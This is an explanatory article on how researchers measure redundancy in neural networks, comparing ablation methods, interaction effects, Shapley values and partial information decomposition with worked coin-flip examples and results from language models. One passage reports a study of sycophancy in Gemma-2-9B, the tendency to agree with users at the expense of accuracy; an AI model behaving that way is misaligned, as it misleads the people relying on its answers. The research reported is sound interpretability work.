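# Measuring redundancy in neural networks: ablation, similarity and information decomposition

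## Redundancy, backups and unused copies

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through successive layers of simple calculations. Training sets the weights, which are the constants in those calculations. Most networks have more parts than their task needs, and researchers call a part redundant when it duplicates another part or when the network could do without it.

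"Redundancy" can refer to either a backup or an unused copy. The two can look identical because both duplicate another part's information, and deleting either one alone doesn't change the output. But a backup keeps the output right when the other part fails, while an unused copy plays no role before or after the failure. Deleting a backup therefore means the output will be wrong if the other part later fails, a risk that deleting an unused copy doesn't create.

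### Units and the weights that follow them

A *unit* is any component being compared. It may be a neuron, which computes a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs, or a convolutional filter, a small detector that slides across an image. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it may be an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. It may also be an expert, one of several sub-networks that some models select from for each input.

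A unit's *activity* is the value it computes on a given input. Activity affects the output only through later weights. In the simplest case, the last layer before the output, units with activities u₁, u₂, … and outgoing weights θ₁, θ₂, … produce the output θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + …. If a unit's θ is zero, removing the unit leaves the output unchanged, however strongly it responds to inputs. Attention heads work similarly. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that the heads of a layer compute in parallel, and the layer then concatenates their results and multiplies them by a single output matrix. Units in early layers reach the output through many such steps, any of which can amplify, cancel or drop their signal.

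### Information, correlation and linear dependence

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, give the standard definitions. The *entropy* of a variable X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The *conditional entropy* H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after an observer has seen Y. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

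I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose a network's input shows the result of a fair coin flip, and one unit outputs 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Seeing the unit's activity reduces the uncertainty about the result from 1 bit to 0, so the unit carries 1 bit about it. A unit that outputs 0 for heads and 1 for tails also carries 1 bit, and so does one that outputs 7 for heads and −3 for tails. A unit that outputs the wrong value one time in ten carries about 0.53 bits.

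Wibral and colleagues extend this to several units with a thought experiment. Three visual neurons each either respond or don't respond to a picture, which is one of four equally likely pictures. Identifying the picture takes 2 bits, and each neuron alone carries 1 bit. Neurons 1 and 2 respond identically, so observing both still gives only 1 bit. Adding neuron 3, which responds to a different part of the picture, brings the total to 2 bits. The individual amounts sum to 3 bits because the sum counts the bit shared by neurons 1 and 2 twice.

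*Correlation* compares two units' activities directly, without using a target such as the coin. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely their relation fits a straight line. If unit A outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 on four inputs and unit B outputs 2, 4, 6, 8, their correlation is 1, and each unit's activity can be calculated from the other's.

*Linear dependence* extends the idea to groups. A unit is linearly dependent on others when some weighted sum of their activities equals its own. Suppose unit A's activities are 1, −1, 1, −1 and unit B's are 1, 1, −1, −1, so that the two are uncorrelated. A unit C whose activities are their sum, 2, 0, 0, −2, has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of them, yet A and B together determine it completely. A search for highly correlated pairs could therefore miss C.

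Correlation can also miss nonlinear relations. If one unit outputs −1, 0 and 1 on three equally likely inputs, and another outputs the squares of those values (1, 0 and 1), their correlation is zero, even though the first unit's output determines the second's and their mutual information is 0.92 bits.

### Three meanings of "redundant"

A unit may be redundant because it carries the same information about a target as another unit, because its activity can be predicted from that of other units, or because the network performs no worse without it.

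The ambiguity of "redundancy" is older than deep learning. *Degeneracy* (2009), an article on robustness in biology, notes that in organisms and machines redundancy means having identical spare parts that can replace failed ones, whereas in information theory it means repeating messages to reduce transmission errors. Wibral and colleagues link the two meanings when they describe representing the same information in several units as a strategy for reliability. However, repeating a message protects it only if the receiver uses the repeated copy.

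Two units can carry the same information even if neither unit's exact activity can be predicted from the other's. For example, each unit may distinguish heads from tails perfectly, and so carry the full bit about a coin flip, while the rest of its activity is noise unrelated to the other's.

The gap between predictability and harmless removal is wider still, and there is a proof of it by construction. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, reserve "redundant" for units whose activities are linear combinations of others in the same layer, and use "prunable" for units whose removal leaves the output nearly unchanged. They start from a network whose last layer has activities u and output weights θ, and double the width of that layer in three ways, none of which changes the output:

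| Activities of the doubled layer | Output weights | Added units predictable from the others? | Added units removable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and a copy of u | θ and 0 | yes | yes |
| u and unrelated activities v | θ and 0 | no | yes |
| u and a copy of u | ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), with b large | yes | no |

The last row is surprising because the network cannot lose either copy, even though the two are perfectly correlated and carry exactly the same information. For example, suppose a single unit has activity 1, with θ = 1 and b = 99. The two copies then have weights of 50 and −49, so the output is 50 − 49 = 1, which is correct. Removing the second copy raises the output to 50, and removing the first lowers it to −49.

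Casper and colleagues point out that a unit may be prunable because it is rarely active, because its outgoing weights are small, or because later layers discard its activity. In none of these cases does another unit fill in for it, so removing a unit without harm does not show that the network has a backup for it.

A backup does not have to be a copy. *Degeneracy* explains that biologists use the word degeneracy for components whose functions overlap only partly, so that they do the same job under some conditions and different jobs under others. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model in which one unit detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both raise the activity of a third unit that predicts the names of countries. The two detectors could substitute for each other on a narrow set of questions but would behave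 differently on others.

### Parallel backups, dormant backups and unused copies

Backups come in two kinds. A *parallel backup* contributes to the output even when every unit is intact, while a *dormant backup* contributes only after another unit is removed.

Philosophers of causation have known both patterns for decades, and Mueller applies their standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, either one alone would have broken the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to a parallel backup. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed. This is called preemption, and it corresponds to a dormant backup. An *unused copy* is a unit that carries the same information as another but does not affect the output, whether or not the other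 unit is present, like a third rock of the same weight that nobody throws. The copies with zero weights in the first row of the table above are the clearest examples.

A ceiling on a later unit's response can be enough to produce parallel backup. Suppose the response is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the input, ranging from 0 to 1, and two units each add 10 to an input that is otherwise −4. With both units present, the input is 16 and the response is practically 1. Removing one unit lowers the input to 6, but the response is still 0.998. Removing both lowers the response to 0.018. An experimenter who removed only one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

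It is less clear how often this happens in large networks. Mueller classifies the backup heads found in language models as preemption, but wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them does measurable damage.

### Information available and information used

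A network can contain an unused copy because information can be present in it without affecting what it does. Neuroscientists face the same problem, and de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, distinguish the "experimenter-as-receiver" from the "cortex-as-receiver". For example, a neuron may fire strongly whenever an animal sees an object, so a scientist can tell from the firing that the object is there. But if that firing rate never influences anything else in the brain, it isn't part of the brain's code for the object. Mutual information between a unit and a target measures what an ideal observer could learn about the target from the unit, even if nothing in the network can or does use that information.

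Researchers usually look for information in a network with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activity of units. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a successful probe implies that the network needs the property. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense did equally well on both kinds of network. In one design it scored 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from the word representations used to initialise the networks. When the researchers started from random representations instead, with the full training data, the probe's accuracy in that design fell to about 61%.

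That experiment varied what the task required. Other researchers have intervened on the information itself, and they also find that information present in a network can have little effect on its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover relations between concepts and their parent categories in all four language models studied, but the directions the probes found had only weak control over the predictions of one of them, Qwen3 14B. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from activity that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activity flipped the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

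If removing information from a network makes its output worse, the network was using that information. If the output does not change, either the network never used the information or something else compensated for the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that redundant representations or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate the depth of nesting, and in the base network its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the depth signal from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, did not reduce accuracy in versions of the network trained on harder tasks. But blocking attention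 from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The harmless removal at one point in the computation did not show that the information was unused. Sharma and colleagues also removed the directions that their probes had found from the vectors that the network uses to compute where to attend. Attention to the correct bracket then fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, depending on how many dimensions they removed. They therefore describe the signal as something the attention mechanism probably uses.

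Removing two parts together can reveal a backup that removing either one alone does not. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe an experiment on mice in which neural activity on both sides of the brain predicted the animal's next movement. Recordings alone could not show whether each side worked by itself, the two sides were redundant, or each depended on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the animal had to move. Either side could apparently maintain the movement plan and restore it to the other.

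Removing two components together is evidence of redundancy only when compared with removing each one alone. Sharma and colleagues also trained four networks to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of them, blocking a single attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, blocking that link was not enough, but blocking the corresponding links in both layers was catastrophic. This would happen if either layer could do the task without the other's link, but also if the network relied on the first layer alone. Blocking only the first layer's link would distinguish the two explanations, because a network with a working backup in the second layer should remain accurate.

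Researchers use three families of measures to look for redundancy. Ablation is *interventional* because it measures what happens when a unit's contribution is removed from the network. Representational similarity compares the activities of units, and partial information decomposition separates the information that units share from the information that only one of them carries or that only their combination provides. Both are usually *observational*, computed from recordings of the undisturbed network. Do the three identify the same units as redundant, and which of them, if any, can distinguish a backup from an unused copy?

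## What removing units measures

An ablation experiment runs a network on the same inputs twice, once intact and once with a unit's activity overwritten, and compares the outputs. The weights don't change. Later layers still receive a value from the ablated unit, so the experimenter has to choose one, and the choice affects the result.

### What replaces the unit's activity

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common ways to ablate a unit. *Zero ablation* sets the unit's activity to zero on every input. *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over a collection of inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the unit's activity on another input drawn at random. *Counterfactual ablation* uses the unit's activity on an edited version of the same input, such as a sentence with different names.

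Replacing a unit's activation deletes whatever information it carried about the input, and may also do damage by inserting false information, which Li and Janson call *spoofing*. Later layers may then respond as if the input were different, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

Spoofing can hide the fact that one unit backs up another. Suppose two units each output 1 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, and a later unit reports heads whenever their sum exceeds 0.75. The intact network is always right. The table shows the drop in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, under four replacements. The last column gives the interaction effect, which is the damage from removing both units minus the sum of the damages from removing each one alone.

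| Replacement | Damage, either unit alone | Damage, both units | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| the mean, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| value on another random flip | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Whether a unit counts as a backup depends on how the other unit fails. Each unit here is a perfect backup if the other goes silent, but no backup if the other sticks at 1, because the later unit then signals heads on every flip.

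An output of zero can carry information. For example, the two units might output 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and the later unit might output heads whenever at least one of them is at 0. Zero ablation then produces the bottom row of the table. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues more generally that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

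Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each at least as damaging as the best one. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods was spoofing.

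The choice of replacement value matters more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation in seven language models. The two losses correlated at 0.988 or more in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in those five models are very close to zero, so the two methods insert almost the same number, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B caused similar drops on a test of school mathematics, 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation. *Successor Heads* (2023) likewise found little difference between mean and resample ablation.

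Zero ablation and mean ablation can agree on a group of heads but differ widely on single heads. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B. They divided the damage from zero-ablating each head by the damage from mean-ablating it. Within a single layer, the ratio was 10.8 for one head and 0.36 for another, so the two methods could rank heads by importance quite differently. Zero ablation also tends to make more components look necessary, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), because zeroing even an irrelevant component can push the inputs of later, relevant ones outside their normal range.

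### Single, joint and cumulative ablation

Let L(S) be the network's error after the experimenter ablates every unit in the set S, and L(∅) the error of the intact network. The error may be the share of wrong answers, the training loss or the distance between the new output and the old one. The damage from removing S is

D(S) = L(S) − L(∅).

*Single ablation* measures D({A}) for one unit at a time, and *joint ablation* measures D({A, B}) for two or more units at once. The interaction effect of a pair is

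I(A, B) = D({A, B}) − D({A}) − D({B}).

*Cumulative ablation* removes units one at a time in a chosen order, such as from most to least damaging or by how much information they carry, and records the damage Dₖ = D({1, …, k}) after each step. The increase at step k, Dₖ − Dₖ₋₁, measures how much unit k matters once the units before it are gone. If two units are perfect backups for each other, whichever is removed first looks worthless and the other looks indispensable.

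Removing more units can do less total damage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 small the same kind of name-completion task and measured the gap between its scores for the right and wrong names. The gap fell by about 4.7 when they replaced the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform the task, but by only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in the model.

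When removing a single unit does almost no damage, the unit could be a backup or an unused copy, and measuring the damage more precisely doesn't show which. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activity, have the same influence on the output under tiny changes, and cause no damage when removed alone. They differ only after the primary unit is removed.

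In the coin example, joint ablation distinguishes mutual backups from an unused copy. When the two units are mutual backups, zero-ablating either one alone does no damage and zero-ablating both does 0.5, so the interaction effect is +0.5. Suppose instead that one unit is an unused copy, with an outgoing weight of zero, and that the later unit's threshold is adjusted if necessary so that it can read the other unit alone. Removing the working unit then does 0.5 damage, removing the copy does none, and removing both does 0.5, so the interaction effect is zero.

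The sign reverses when the task requires both units. Suppose A and B encode the results of two different coin flips, and the network outputs whether exactly one coin landed heads (XOR). Zeroing either unit, or both, reduces accuracy from 1 to 0.5, which is chance. The interaction effect is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. If the network instead outputs whether both coins landed heads (AND), zeroing A, B or both makes it output "no" every time, which is wrong a quarter of the time. The interaction effect is then −0.25.

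The AND result also depends on the replacement value. Setting one unit to 1 lowers performance by 0.25, and setting both to 1 lowers it by 0.75 because the network then always outputs "yes". The interaction effect becomes +0.25. A positive effect is expected when units back each other up, but here neither unit can perform the other's function.

Rearranging the formula gives a useful way to read it:

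I(A, B) = [D({A, B}) − D({A})] − D({B}).

The term in brackets is the damage from removing B after A has been removed, so a positive interaction effect means that B matters more when A is absent. Gong and colleagues use this pattern to look for backups. In GPT-2 small, the correct name's lead over the wrong name was initially 2.57. Removing three heads that help write the correct name lowered this lead by 0.28. Removing those three together with eight known backup heads lowered it by 1.30, more than the 0.67 sum of their separate effects. The effects of removing random sets of heads were roughly additive.

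### One sign, opposite labels

Researchers disagree on whether two units are redundant when removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, or when it does less. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes and colleagues (2019) removed units singly and in pairs from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For some pairs, such as units 4 and 16 or units 12 and 19, the joint damage exceeded the sum of the single damages, which Meyes and colleagues interpreted as redundancy. Kadem and Zheng likewise describe components as redundant when removing either one has a small effect but removing both has a large one.

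Several studies from 2026 use the word for the opposite result. Jain and colleagues divide the joint damage of two heads by the sum of their single damages, and call pairs with a ratio below 1 redundant and pairs above 1 synergistic. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, applies the same rule to differences instead of ratios. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) also use differences in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*. They removed attention heads and a set of influential neurons, separately and together, from language models trained on medical questions, and measured how much the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor fell.

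| Units removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Interaction effect | Interpretation in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads and their backups, GPT-2 small (Gong and colleagues) | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 | backups |
| Heads 9 and 3, layer 22, Gemma-2-9B (Jain and colleagues) | 0.018 | 0.032 | +0.014 | synergistic |
| Heads 10 and 11, layer 22, Gemma-2-9B (Jain and colleagues) | 0.019 | 0.004 | −0.015 | strongly redundant |
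| Heads 1 and 2, layer 0, particle network (*Dissecting Jet-Tagger*) | 2.244 | 0.732 | −1.512 | redundant |
| Heads and influential neurons, AlphaMed-8B (Shreyas and colleagues) | 7.628 | 5.822 | −1.806 | redundant |

Both conventions have a sound intuition behind them, but they belong to different experiments. Suppose the experimenter starts with both units removed and restores them. Restoring A alone gains D({A, B}) − D({B}), restoring B alone gains D({A, B}) − D({A}), and restoring both gains D({A, B}). The joint gain minus the sum of the single gains is then

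D({A}) + D({B}) − D({A, B}) = −I(A, B).

When two units back each other up, adding both improves performance by less than the sum of their separate gains, because either one restores the whole function. Similarly, adding up the information in two identical neurons counts what they share twice. Redundancy therefore makes the joint gain or joint information smaller than the sum of the separate amounts, but it makes the damage from removing both units larger than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

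Vaidvanathan and colleagues define two interactions in one paper, with opposite sign conventions. Their interaction between a head and the rest of the network follows the convention for gains and is negative for backup heads. Their interaction among several ablated heads follows the convention for damage. Removing the main name heads raises one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31, so this interaction is positive.

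Comparing the gain from restoring a unit with the damage from removing it is another way to interpret a low single-ablation score. If two units back each other up, removing one has no effect, but restoring one to a network that lacks both repairs all the damage. If a unit is an unused copy, neither removing nor restoring it has any effect. With AND and XOR, removing one unit does harm, and restoring only one has no effect. Removal and restoration can give substantially different results in real models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads in GPT-2 medium on the name task by each method, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares restoration with zero ablation at the same sites in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and finds gaps of 0.224 to 0.852 across all five examples tested. Part of that gap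 may come from the different replacement values.

### What the negative pairs could be

In three rows of the table the joint damage is below the sum. None of them looks like a pair of mutual backups.

In a separate analysis of Gemma-2-9B, Jain and colleagues report damage of 0.005 from removing head 10, 0.011 from removing head 11, and 0.004 from removing both. If head 10 compensated for the loss of head 11, removing head 10 as well should increase the damage, but it reduced the damage from 0.011 to 0.004. This is evidence against their description of the two as "mutually substitutable backup heads".

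The same must be true of at least one head in the particle network. The damages from removing each head alone add up to 2.244, so the larger is at least 1.122. Removing both heads did much less damage, 0.732, so removing the other head as well undid some of the harm.

Removing two units with opposing effects can change the output less than removing either one alone. In an extreme case constructed by Casper and colleagues, two copies of a unit have output weights of 50 and −49, so removing both shifts the output by only 1, far less than removing either one. The copies' activity is redundant, but calling the units redundant would be dangerously misleading about their function.

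AlphaMed-8B shows a different pattern. The impairment was 5.557 after removing the heads, 2.071 after removing the neurons, and 5.822 after removing both. Once the heads were gone, removing the neurons added only about 0.27. The neurons may have been processing what the heads delivered, so that removing them made little difference without the heads. Alternatively, the model may already have lost most of what it could lose. Shreyas and colleagues interpret the result as overlap between the two pathways. The pathways may carry overlapping information, but if the neurons were a backup for the heads, removing them should have mattered more once the heads were gone, and it mattered less. As Shreyas and colleagues point out, the result is a single, unreplicated measurement. The interaction effects in their five other models were no larger than 0.36 in either direction.

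If removing two units together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, that is better evidence of a backup, but it isn't proof either. Meyes and colleagues also found that removing units 5 and 10 together improved accuracy by 5.16 points, while removing them individually improved it by 3.14 and 0.45 points. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects, even though neither unit was helping. Perhaps each unit partly reproduced the other's mistake.

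### How the scale of the output creates interactions

An interaction effect depends on the scale used to measure damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that their interaction term is proportional to the curvature of the function that connects the units to the measured output. If that function is a sum, the interaction is zero. The experimenter wants to detect curvature inside the network, but a nonlinear measure of damage adds curvature of its own.

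Whether two units interact can depend on whether damage is measured by accuracy or by the correct answer's lead. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 points, and two units contribute 2 points each. Removing either unit cuts the lead to 1, so the network still answers correctly. Removing both cuts it to −1, and the answer is wrong. On the accuracy scale, this is a large positive interaction, and each unit counts as a parallel backup for the other. On the scale of the lead, the damage is 2 for each unit alone and 4 for both together, so there is no interaction.

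*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images when the picture contradicts common knowledge, and ablates the heads that promote the common-knowledge answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing any single head would not have changed 85.5% of the answers that changed when all 21 were removed. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. The high figure for Qwen-VL may reflect heads whose effects add up rather than extensive backup, since removing single heads still reduced the lead of the common-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

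Jain and colleagues measure damage as *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)],

where p(y) is the probability that the intact network gives to the next word y, and q(y) is the probability after ablation. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive if they differ, whichever way the predictions have moved. For small changes it is roughly quadratic. Let δ be the list of changes in the network's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Then

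KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The matrix F, which Gong and colleagues also use, weights the changes by how much they affect the probabilities.

Take two units that do not interact, so that removing both changes the logits by exactly δ_A + δ_B. Expanding the square gives

D({A, B}) ≈ D({A}) + D({B}) + δ_AᵀFδ_B.

The last term is there even though the units don't interact. It measures whether their removal moves the predictions in the same direction. Dividing by the sum of the single damages gives

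joint damage / sum ≈ 1 + 2c√(D({A})D({B})) / (D({A}) + D({B})),

where c is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. For two equally damaging units the ratio is simply 1 + c, which can be anything from 0 to 2.

Suppose a network gives two possible answers equal probability, and removing either of two units moves the difference between their logits by 0.2. Each single ablation produces a KL divergence of about 0.005. If the two ablations move the difference in the same direction, removing both units moves it by 0.4 and produces a divergence of about 0.020, twice the sum of the single-ablation divergences. If they move it in opposite directions, removing both produces zero divergence.

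The pairs that Jain and colleagues report have ratios between 0.161 and 1.740. Heads 10 and 11 have a ratio of 0.235 and single damages of 0.005 and 0.011. Two heads with those damages that don't interact could produce any ratio from about 0.07 to 1.93, depending on the directions of their effects. The pair labelled "synergistic", with a ratio of 1.740, is also within the range for heads that don't interact, so neither label follows from the ratio. The problem grows with the size of the group, because n equally damaging units that all push the same way have a joint KL divergence n times the sum of their individual divergences. Jain and colleagues find ratios of 0.169 to 0.239 for groups of six heads and 0.963 to 1.483 for groups of ten, and differences in direction could explain those too.

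Either of two changes to the method avoids the problem. An experimenter can use a signed quantity, such as the difference between two logits, as Shreyas and colleagues do. Alternatively, the experimenter can follow Gong and colleagues and measure the effect of removing B after A as the distance between the network without A and the network without either, instead of measuring everything from the intact network. If the units don't interact, removing B changes the logits by δ_B whether or not A is present, so the measured effect is also the same, provided that the weights F stay fixed.

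Ratios have another weakness on signed scales, because the single damages can sum to nearly zero and inflate the ratio. The largest ratio in the data of Shreyas and colleagues, 0.678, is an interaction effect of 0.122 divided by an expected damage of 0.180. AlphaMed-8B has a ratio of only −0.237, although its interaction effect is almost fifteen times as large.

### Testing every combination

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) traces the practice of removing groups of units to check for redundancy to work by Sietsma and Dow in 1988, and notes that it soon requires too much computation to be practical. A network with n units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. The six heads in the particle network form 15 pairs, and its researchers tested them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 10,296 pairs. One of the medical models has 663,552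 candidate neurons, which form about 220 billion pairs.

Pairs may not be enough, either. If three units all back one another up, removing any two does no damage, and every pairwise interaction effect is zero. The backup appears only when all three are gone. Gong and colleagues and Vaidvanathan and colleagues both extend the interaction effect to larger sets by alternately adding and subtracting the damage from every subset:

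I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) D(S), summed over all subsets S of T,

where |T| is the number of units in T. The damage from removing a set is then exactly the sum of the interaction terms of all its non-empty subsets, counting the single damages as terms of size one. For the three backups, only the term for the full trio differs from zero.

Gong and colleagues avoid testing every subset of heads by removing one group of important heads and measuring each remaining head with and without that group. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of remaining heads, and the comparison includes interactions of every order between each of these heads and the group. However, the experimenter must already know which group to remove.

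*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, are a way to include many combinations without choosing one group in advance. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies them to the units of neural networks. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the units in S are active. Imagine switching the units on one at a time in a random order, and record how much performance improves when unit i joins. Its Shapley value is the average improvement over all possible orders:

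φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that doesn't contain i. The values of all the units add up to the total improvement from switching on the whole network, and a unit that never changes performance gets zero.

Shapley values distinguish a backup from an unused copy. In the coin example, switching on either of two mutual backups raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and switching on the other then adds nothing. Each unit is switched on first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. If one unit is instead an unused copy, its Shapley value is zero and the working unit's is 0.5.

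However, the average can be the same for backups as for units that are both necessary. In the XOR network, the first unit added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5, so each again has a value of 0.25. A dormant backup also has the same value as the unit it protects, because either one restores the function when it is added first.

Exact Shapley values require a measurement for every subset, so in large networks researchers estimate them from random samples. Most of those samples are networks with many parts missing, whose behaviour may have little to do with that of the intact network. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) screens attention heads by removing random combinations of them, first 32 at a time and then only eight, to limit the side effects of removing so many. Finally, it selects five heads and measures all 31 subsets of them, reporting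 the damage from removing each head alone and the departures from additivity alongside Shapley-style averages. Together, these measurements make it easy to distinguish a pair of backups from an XOR pair.

Methods that skip some subsets of units must make assumptions about how units combine. *MinShap* (2026), which proposes a variant of the Shapley value for redundancy, assumes that a component which adds nothing to one set of active components will add nothing to a larger set. An XOR pair violates this assumption, because each unit adds nothing alone but 0.5 once the other is active. *MinShap* acknowledges that the assumption may also fail in networks that have strong redundancy or that reconfigure after an ablation.

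## What partial information decomposition measures

Partial information decomposition (PID) uses the recorded activity of several units on many inputs, together with a *target* such as the correct label, without removing any units. It divides the information the units carry about the target according to which units an observer would need to see to obtain it.

### Three equations and four unknowns

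Williams and Beer (2010) introduced the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. For two units A and B and a target T, they distinguish four parts. Redundant information (Red) is available from A alone and also from B alone. Unique information is available from A but not from B, written Unq(A), or from B but not from A, written Unq(B). Synergy (Syn) is available only from A and B together. The parts have to add up to ordinary mutual information:

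I(A:T) = Red + Unq(A)

I(B:T) = Red + Unq(B)

I(A,B:T) = Red + Unq(A) + Unq(B) + Syn

The last line gives the information that someone who sees both units has about the target. (The colon distinguishes mutual information from the interaction effect I(A, B).)

A recording gives the three quantities on the left, so there are three equations for four unknowns. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) points out that fixing any one of the unknowns determines the other three. Standard information theory doesn't fix any of them, so PID needs an extra definition, usually of redundancy.

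Some facts hold under every definition. Subtracting the third equation from the sum of the first two gives

I(A:T) + I(B:T) − I(A,B:T) = Red − Syn.

This difference is the *co-information*. Some researchers reverse its sign and call it interaction information, so a positive value can mean either mostly redundancy or mostly synergy, depending on the paper. The value can also be zero when redundancy and synergy are both present, as in an example from Williams and Beer that contains half a bit of each.

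If none of the four parts may be negative, the equations also require redundancy to be at least the co-information and at most the smaller of I(A:T) and I(B:T). Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) derive these bounds in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*.

The bounds fully determine the decomposition in two simple cases. In the first, A, B and the target all equal the result of the same fair coin flip. All three measured quantities are then 1 bit, which makes both bounds 1 bit. The redundancy is therefore 1 bit, and the unique information and synergy are 0. In the second, A and B show two independent fair flips, and the target is whether exactly one coin landed heads (XOR). Each unit alone carries 0 bits about the target, and the two together carry 1. The redundancy and unique information must therefore be 0, so the whole bit is synergy.

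Definitions of redundancy can disagree when the target is instead whether both coins landed heads (AND). The answer is "yes" a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If A shows tails, the answer is "no", and if A shows heads, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Knowing A therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so A carries 0.311 bits about the answer. B carries the same amount, and both together carry all 0.811. These values allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.311 bits, with the synergy always 0.189 bits larger than the redundancy.

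The equations allow an even wider range of decompositions when the target is the pair of results itself, a case researchers call COPY. Each unit carries 1 bit about the target, and both together carry 2. The equations allow the obvious reading, in which each unit has 1 bit of unique information, but they also allow no unique information, 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

### Four definitions of redundancy

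*Minimum mutual information* is the simplest definition. It sets the redundancy to its upper bound:

Red = min[I(A:T), I(B:T)].

The unit that carries less information then has no unique information at all, even if the two units carry information about different things.

The definition that Williams and Beer proposed, *I_min*, compares the units separately for each value t of the target:

I_min = Σ p(t) min[i_A(t), i_B(t)], where i_A(t) = Σ p(a|t) log₂ [p(t|a)/p(t)].

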